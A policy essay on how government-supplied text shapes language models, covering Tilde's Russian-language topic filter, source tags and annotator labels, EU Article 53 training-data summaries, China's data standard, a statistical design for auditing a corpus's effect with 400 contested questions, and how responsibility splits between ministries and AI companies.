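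Bergmanis and colleagues explain that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where people can be imprisoned for up to 15 years for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine. Russia also restricts speech supporting LGBT rights, while EU law protects people from discrimination over sexual orientation. The team argues that Russian text on these subjects is one-sided because the law suppresses opposing views, whereas the team's text in other languages comes from places where people can disagree. The claim about other languages is doubtful for Turkish, one of the 34 languages, since Turkey has jailed many journalists. The team did not apply the topic filter to Turkish text.

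Nobody knows how the filter changed TildeOpen's answers. The team could not afford to train a second model without the filter and has not tested TildeOpen for political bias. It warns that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda, and that strict filtering may have removed social and cultural nuance found in places such as forums.

A Russian speaker in Riga could object that this is also state-informed selection. Public authorities drew up some of the blocklists, and EU governments support Ukraine, so they are not neutral judges of text about the war. The team answers that complying with the bans is a legal duty, "not a research decision or an editorial choice". That explains why Tilde blocked the sites, but it also confirms that public authorities helped select the text.

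The topic filter is different because Tilde chose it. The company can fairly reply that the Russian government had already selected the text by punishing people who wrote anything else, and that leaving the text unfiltered would have passed on that government's choice. China's draft standard protects the state that wrote it from criticism. Tilde has also published its method, so others can criticize it or train a model differently.

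But the filter is poorly suited to its purpose. Tilde objects that the text gives only one side, while the clusters group documents by subject, whichever side they take. An article on the war by Meduza, an exiled Russian news site based in Riga, would probably end up in the same cluster as a report from Russian state television, in which case Tilde would have deleted some of the dissent that Russian law tries to suppress. Blocking state sources and adding text by exiled journalists would fit the justification better, although somebody would still have to choose the journalists.

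### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers can also keep conflicting text and judgements and record whose they are. For example, they can store several reference answers to the same question. For the sea between Korea and Japan, one answer could use "East Sea", another "Sea of Japan", and a third could explain both names. If the answers aren't labelled by whose view they represent, the model will learn to give each one about as often as it appears in the data, and users will get one by chance. Labels can help, although fine-tuned models have had trouble telling neighbouring political positions apart.

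KCaQA has 12 answers to each question: four models each wrote one answer at each of three reading levels. The answers differ in difficulty and style but were not designed to represent different viewpoints. Yoo and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on the advanced-level answers in Korean, and its score on a test of South Korean social values rose from 0.679 to 0.744. The score reached 0.736 with a version of the data whose learning goals came from GPT-5.2 instead of the curriculum, so most of the improvement did not depend on the official text. The scores do not show whether the training changed the name the model uses for the sea or preserved any disagreement.

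Another method is to keep each annotator's label. Suppose five people judge an answer that gives only "Sea of Japan", and three accept it. A majority vote would record the answer as acceptable and discard the two objections. If the developer keeps all five labels, the model can learn that about 60 percent of these annotators would accept the answer. If the developer also records each annotator's background, the model could learn which kinds of people tend to object.

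The result still depends on whom the developer recruits. To check KCaQA, Yoo and colleagues chose three annotators for each language, all of whom had grown up in South Korea and studied its curriculum for at least five years. They gave the Japanese examples an average of 9.51 out of 10 for cultural appropriateness. Annotators from Japan might have disliked a rule that adds "East Sea" to every mention of the "Sea of Japan", but keeping each annotator's label does not record an objection that none of them held. Individual labels also suit questions of value better than questions of fact. If one annotator in five believes that North Korea was behind the Gwangju uprising, a model should not learn that the claim has a 20 percent chance of being true.

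Source tags record who wrote a text. A developer could put "Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017" above a document and keep the line there during training. The overall probability of a name is an average over the sources $s$:

$$P(\text{name}) = \sum_s P(\text{name} \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Tags make it easier for the model to learn the separate terms $P(\text{name} \mid s)$, so it can report what each government calls the sea. Without them, it has to infer the source from the wording.

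Asia Business Daily's *Searching for "Japanese Territory" on Naver Shows Dokdo* reports that South Korea's leading web portal included the Dokdo islands in its answer, and that a check traced the statement to material from Japan's foreign ministry. Readers who know the source can treat the statement as Japan's claim, but a model trained on it without a source tag might learn it as fact.

Tags based on web addresses are less useful once other sites copy a text, and most of the Chinese state-coordinated news in CulturaX came from sites that had copied it. Asking a model to cite sources does not guarantee balance. In the experiment on the Spratly Islands, researchers gave GPT-4o documents in the language of the question and asked it to cite them, and its answer in English changed from Vietnam to China.

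## How a public training set could be held to account

Source tags let a model learn who wrote a text. People who want to challenge an official corpus also need to know why officials chose the text, what they left out and which models were trained on it. A government that publishes a corpus owes answers to several groups with different claims on it.

Citizens have the strongest claim, since they pay for the corpus and it describes them. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *AI-Ready Public Corpora*, treat the government as a trustee. They argue that official text is a by-product of public work, so taxpayers have in effect already paid for it and no agency owns it outright. A trustee should give reasons, hear objections and correct mistakes.

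Developers can turn the corpus down, so the government owes them less. They need accurate records, permission that stays valid and a warning when an item turns out to be wrong. Users abroad cannot vote for the government and may not know that it supplied training data. They should at least be able to find out whether a model was trained on the corpus, and to report factual errors. If a South Korean corpus dates the name "Sea of Japan" to the wrong century, a Japanese user has as good a case for a correction as a Korean user, because the evidence is the same.

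### From selection to notice

A ministry should tell citizens its selection criteria before it collects anything. Taiwan's digital ministry publishes criteria, though almost any agency report would meet them. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of contents does not explain why somebody included a text or how anyone could contest that choice. Orr is writing about companies, which often describe their datasets afterwards as the result of an orderly plan, even though staff made many decisions as they went along. A ministry could avoid this by writing down its reasons for including or rejecting documents at the time. Taiwan's procedure for agencies does not include this step.

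Developers and researchers also need provenance records. Taiwan's agencies already record the basics, including the licence. Zheng and Yang cite an audit in which over 70 percent of AI datasets lacked licence information. A fuller record would also list who shortened, translated or labelled the text and any limits on the consent of the people in it. The CARE principles recommend part of this for data about Indigenous peoples.

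In a notice-and-comment procedure, a public body publishes a draft, invites objections and answers the main ones before it decides. American agencies make many of their rules this way. The European Commission received over 430 responses when it consulted on rules for AI models, including the form companies now use to describe their training data. Taiwan's procedure for its corpus has no public comment step. A ministry could invite comments on its criteria and on the items most likely to cause a dispute, such as official histories from the martial-law years, since nobody could usefully comment on 8,000 datasets one at a time.

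People whose objections fail need someone outside the ministry to appeal to. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) describes an EU complaint tool that any person or company can use, but it covers breaches by AI companies, not a ministry's choice of text. An independent reviewer of a corpus is so far only a proposal. In disputes about facts, the reviewer could borrow the test from Japan's Supreme Court and ask whether the ministry had misdescribed the research. Evidence cannot settle what to call the East Sea, so the reviewer could make the ministry label the name as its own choice or add documents that use the other name. Developers should also be able to see that an item is under challenge, because the reviewer's later decision will not change a model already trained on it.

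Version history matters most to developers and to anyone investigating a model later. Companies that describe their training data under EU law must number each version of the description and link to earlier ones. A ministry could do the same for the corpus itself, with a public log of every addition, edit and deletion. It could also publish a hash of each file, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character changes. A developer with an old copy could then prove what the ministry had released. If privacy law forced a deletion, the log could keep the entry without the text.

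The selection criteria for a corpus could lapse after four years unless parliament renewed them. The US guidance on buying unbiased AI has an expiry date, but for a corpus this too is only an idea. A fixed date would help because a government that can choose when to hold a review may examine its predecessor's text but not its own.

Companies largely decide for themselves whether to tell users about government training data. Taiwan's licence requires developers to name the dataset, but few bank customers will look up what the bank's chatbot was trained on. A notice inside the chatbot could name the governments that supplied text and link to each corpus. This would probably do little to protect users from influence, but voters could see which ministry to complain to.

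### What European law makes companies publish

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train any general-purpose model they offer in Europe. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which covers every stage of training from pre-training to fine-tuning and applies to both open and closed models. It does not cover text that a model only retrieves while answering.

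| Kind of data | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| All text together | one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Large public datasets | name and link |
| Smaller public datasets | a general description |
| Datasets licensed from rights holders | whether it used any, and whether they hold text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | the names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
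| Pages it crawled | its crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of web domains by amount of content (fewer for small companies) |
| Data from its users | which of its services supplied the data |
| Text that AI models wrote | which models |
| Anything else, such as examples that people labelled for it | a description in words |

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that such broad ranges make the disclosure less informative. A company that trained on 11 trillion tokens ticks the same box as one that trained on 40 trillion.

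The form has no field for whether a public body supplied a dataset, and its definition of "large" makes official text easy to miss. A public dataset is large if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public datasets of its type that the company used. If those datasets held 15 trillion tokens of text, the threshold would be 450 billion, far above the 50 billion in the first Chinese Internet Basic Corpus. The company could describe that corpus as "Chinese web text" without naming it. A dataset's size is also a poor guide to its influence on a model, especially in fine-tuning.

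Companies must describe how they remove content that is illegal under EU law, but they do not have to describe how they select data for other reasons. A Chinese company that deleted posts to meet China's data standard would therefore have no field for reporting the deletions.

A government that trains its own model must publish a summary of its training data under Article 53 of the EU AI Act. Poland's digital ministry published one for its PLLuM model. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gives the summary a B+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. If the ministry had instead given the same training text to a company, Article 53 would not have required the ministry to publish anything.

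The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and request corrections, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they concerned security, safety and copyright. The office is now investigating the summaries too, according to the tracker. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025.

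The prospect of enforcement seems to have had some effect. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By early December, the tracker had 80 summaries, including some from each of these six companies, and listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Switzerland's Apertus gets an A and an A+.

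These grades measure how well a company filled in the form, using a checklist of 242 points, so a high grade does not mean the data is balanced. The image model Bria 3.2 gets an A+ for usefulness partly because it was trained only on licensed material, about which companies have to disclose very little on the form. A company that licensed all its text from one ministry could score just as high.

### Chinese records and the Fudan framework

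China's draft data standard calls for more detailed company records than the EU does, but the records are for regulators. An official may be able to trace a forum post to its web address, while the person who wrote the post cannot find out whether a company deleted it.

Zheng and Yang's Fudan framework would give the public more information about corpora that public bodies build. Of its four public tests, openness and legitimacy are the most relevant to accountability. Openness concerns how officials run the corpus and does not require free access to the text. The public should be able to learn who commissioned the corpus, why, and how it was funded. Officials should document sources, labelling rules, quality checks and ethics reviews, then report regularly on who uses the corpus and for what. The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus falls short of this test, since the announcements of its latest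 version did not name its sources.

Legitimacy means that content agrees with the law, ethics and the values of society. The legal part covers clear sources, copyright and privacy. The ethical part includes keeping out sexism, racial prejudice and hate speech, a rule that a government and its critics could both accept. Social values are harder to apply, because Zheng and Yang do not explain who decides what those values are or how anyone could contest that decision. They also fault existing standards for mostly filtering out bad content and offering too little positive guidance. On that reading, a ministry could make a corpus more legitimate by adding praise of its own policies.

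The openness test would make this easier to notice, so it is the more useful of the two tests for anyone outside the government. Both tests are still proposals. Zheng and Yang did not apply them to a real corpus, and they call for case studies.

### An audit with 400 questions

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares data summaries to nutrition labels on food. A reviewer could approve every document in a corpus and still miss its overall effect, since training GPT-4.1 on even bland workplace advice moved its politics to the left. Somebody therefore has to measure how the text changes a model.

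Suppose an auditor trains two copies of a model, one with the official corpus and one with independent text in its place, and puts 400 contested questions to both. For each question, a judge who does not know which copy is which picks the answer more favourable to the government. If the corpus makes no difference, the copy trained on it should win about half the time, with a margin for chance of

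$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5 percentage points either way. The factor 1.96 gives a range that covers 95 percent of the results chance would produce. A share of 52 percent (208 wins) is then no evidence of an effect, while 60 percent (240 wins) is strong evidence that the two copies differ.

An audit of this size can still miss small effects. If the true share is 55 percent, it will detect the difference only about half the time. If the share is 57 percent, it will do so about four times in five.

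| Questions | Margin around 50 percent | True share the audit would detect four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 64% |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 57% |
| 1,600 | 2.5 points | 53.5% |
| 4,900 | 1.4 points | 52% |

Llama 2 trained on scripted Chinese news won almost 80 percent of comparisons, an effect that even 100 questions would have been enough to detect. A corpus of dictionaries and annual reports would probably have a much weaker effect, and an auditor would need thousands of questions to detect it.

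The questions also have to be about different things. If the 400 consist of 40 disputes in ten wordings each, and the answers within a dispute always move together, they count as only 40 questions and the margin grows to about 15 points. A corpus that made answers about history more favourable and answers about housing less so might also score 50 percent overall, because opposite shifts can cancel out. Auditors can check each subject separately, but they should choose the subjects beforehand. With ten independent subjects, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent.

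Two copies can also differ by chance, because training involves random choices such as the order of the documents. To account for this, the auditor has to train several pairs rather than just ask one pair more questions, and compare some copies that both lack the corpus to see how much they differ anyway.

A clear shift in the model's answers can be an improvement, so experts still have to read the answers that changed. For example, if court judgments in the corpus stopped the model from blaming North Korea for the Gwangju uprising, the audit would record a shift that historians would welcome.

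### State text that is already there

The copy trained without the corpus will still have been trained on official text from the web. In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues released WorldStateMedia, an open dataset described in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). It contains 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, about half of them repeats from one web crawl to the next. The team took a list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control each one, and extracted pages with those outlets' web addresses from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open pre-training collections.

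State media made up less than 1 percent of the English pages in each crawl, but 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, 7.8 percent of the Belarusian and 6.8 percent of the Māori. A high share doesn't necessarily mean propaganda, because "state media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. All of the Māori state media pages came from such broadcasters, while government-controlled outlets published 59 percent of the Uyghur state media pages.

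The share of English state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often than controlled ones. Broadcasters that keep their articles out of training sets may therefore be increasing the share that comes from governments that want theirs included.

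An auditor could use the dataset to estimate how much state text on a subject a model was probably trained on, or to choose languages that need closer testing. But the dataset finds articles by web address, so it misses copies on other sites, where most of the Chinese state-coordinated news in CulturaX was found. It also applies the 2025 ratings to every year, although some outlets have gained or lost independence since 2013. And it covers only news on the open web, so it cannot show whether a company trained a model on a ministry's corpus.

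Li and colleagues also let four older models look up state media articles before answering questions about disputed territories. The answers agreed with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 settings and more often in 2. Neither an audit of training data nor an EU summary would reveal this effect.

### Who answers for what

When a chatbot gives a slanted answer, the ministry can blame the company's training and the company can blame the ministry's text. A fairer rule would hold each responsible for its own decisions. The ministry would answer for what it selected and left out, and for the accuracy of the text. The company would answer for how much of the text it used, at which stage of training, what other data it added and how the finished model behaves.

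Suppose a ministry's report calls the Gwangju uprising a riot, and a company includes the report ten times in its fine-tuning data. The ministry should have to defend the word "riot", and the company should have to explain why it repeated the report. Without records from both, a court could not tell which of them was responsible for what. The report's official status does not excuse the company, which was free to check the report or leave it out.

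The more control a state has over how a model is trained, the more responsibility it bears for the model's output. A ministry shares responsibility if it writes example answers or requires contractors to use its corpus, but it bears little if it only publishes a dictionary under an open licence and a chatbot later insults a minority. England's education department accepted a little of this responsibility when it required grant winners to use its content store.

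Users abroad will usually have to go to the company, because they have no power over the ministry. But under the EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model has to summarise only the data it added, though it must also name the original model and link to its summary if there is one. If the original has no summary, a user cannot trace an official corpus that went into it.

### Cost, secrecy and capture

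Officials may object that all this would cost too much and discourage agencies from releasing any text. Wang, He and Zheng (2026) found in *Construction, Sharing and Opening of AI Public Corpora* that many local governments in China already hold text back because they lack incentives and skills or fear security problems. More paperwork could lead them to hold back more.

The paperwork can be modest. If staff spent an hour on each of the 8,000 datasets in Taiwan's corpus, five people would need about a year. If they marked one dataset in 20 as contested, comments and appeals would concern 400 datasets. Training pairs of large models, one with the corpus and one without, costs far more, so an auditor might use small models or add the corpus to a nearly finished one. Adding it late would probably exaggerate its effect, but that is acceptable in a test meant to flag possible problems. A ministry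 would need to run the test only before major releases.

Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. xAI has made this argument in court against a California law that, like the EU's, requires summaries of training data. It also argues that the law forces it to speak, according to Sokhansanj (2026), *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. A federal judge refused to temporarily block the law, and xAI asked an appeals court on 18 November to reverse that ruling. The appeals court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

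A company has some reason to keep its exact mix of data secret, since rivals could copy it, but a ministry has no competitors and so has very little reason of this kind to keep a public corpus secret. A company could say publicly that it used the corpus and at what stage of training, and give the exact amounts to a regulator in confidence. Ministries do have to withhold some text for privacy or security, but they can usually say publicly that they withheld something and on what legal ground.

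The hardest objection to answer is that the review body could be captured. A ministry that appoints and pays the reviewers can choose friendly ones, and AI companies employ many of the people with the right skills. Rule-making for AI already shows signs of the problem. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has to enforce definitions that still depend partly on companies' own criteria, and Blankvoort and colleagues note that the Commission finished its template in private.

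Parliament, courts and universities could each appoint some of the reviewers, who would serve a single long term with a budget fixed in advance. That would make capture slower and more visible but would not rule it out. Outsiders also need to be able to repeat the audit. The reviewers could publish the corpus versions, the judges' choices and half of the questions, and hold back the other half until the audit is over so that companies cannot train their models to pass it. If a university then got 60 percent where the official audit had reported 50, the reviewers would have to explain the difference. This only works if the university is free to publish its result, and it may not be in the countries where official text most needs checking.
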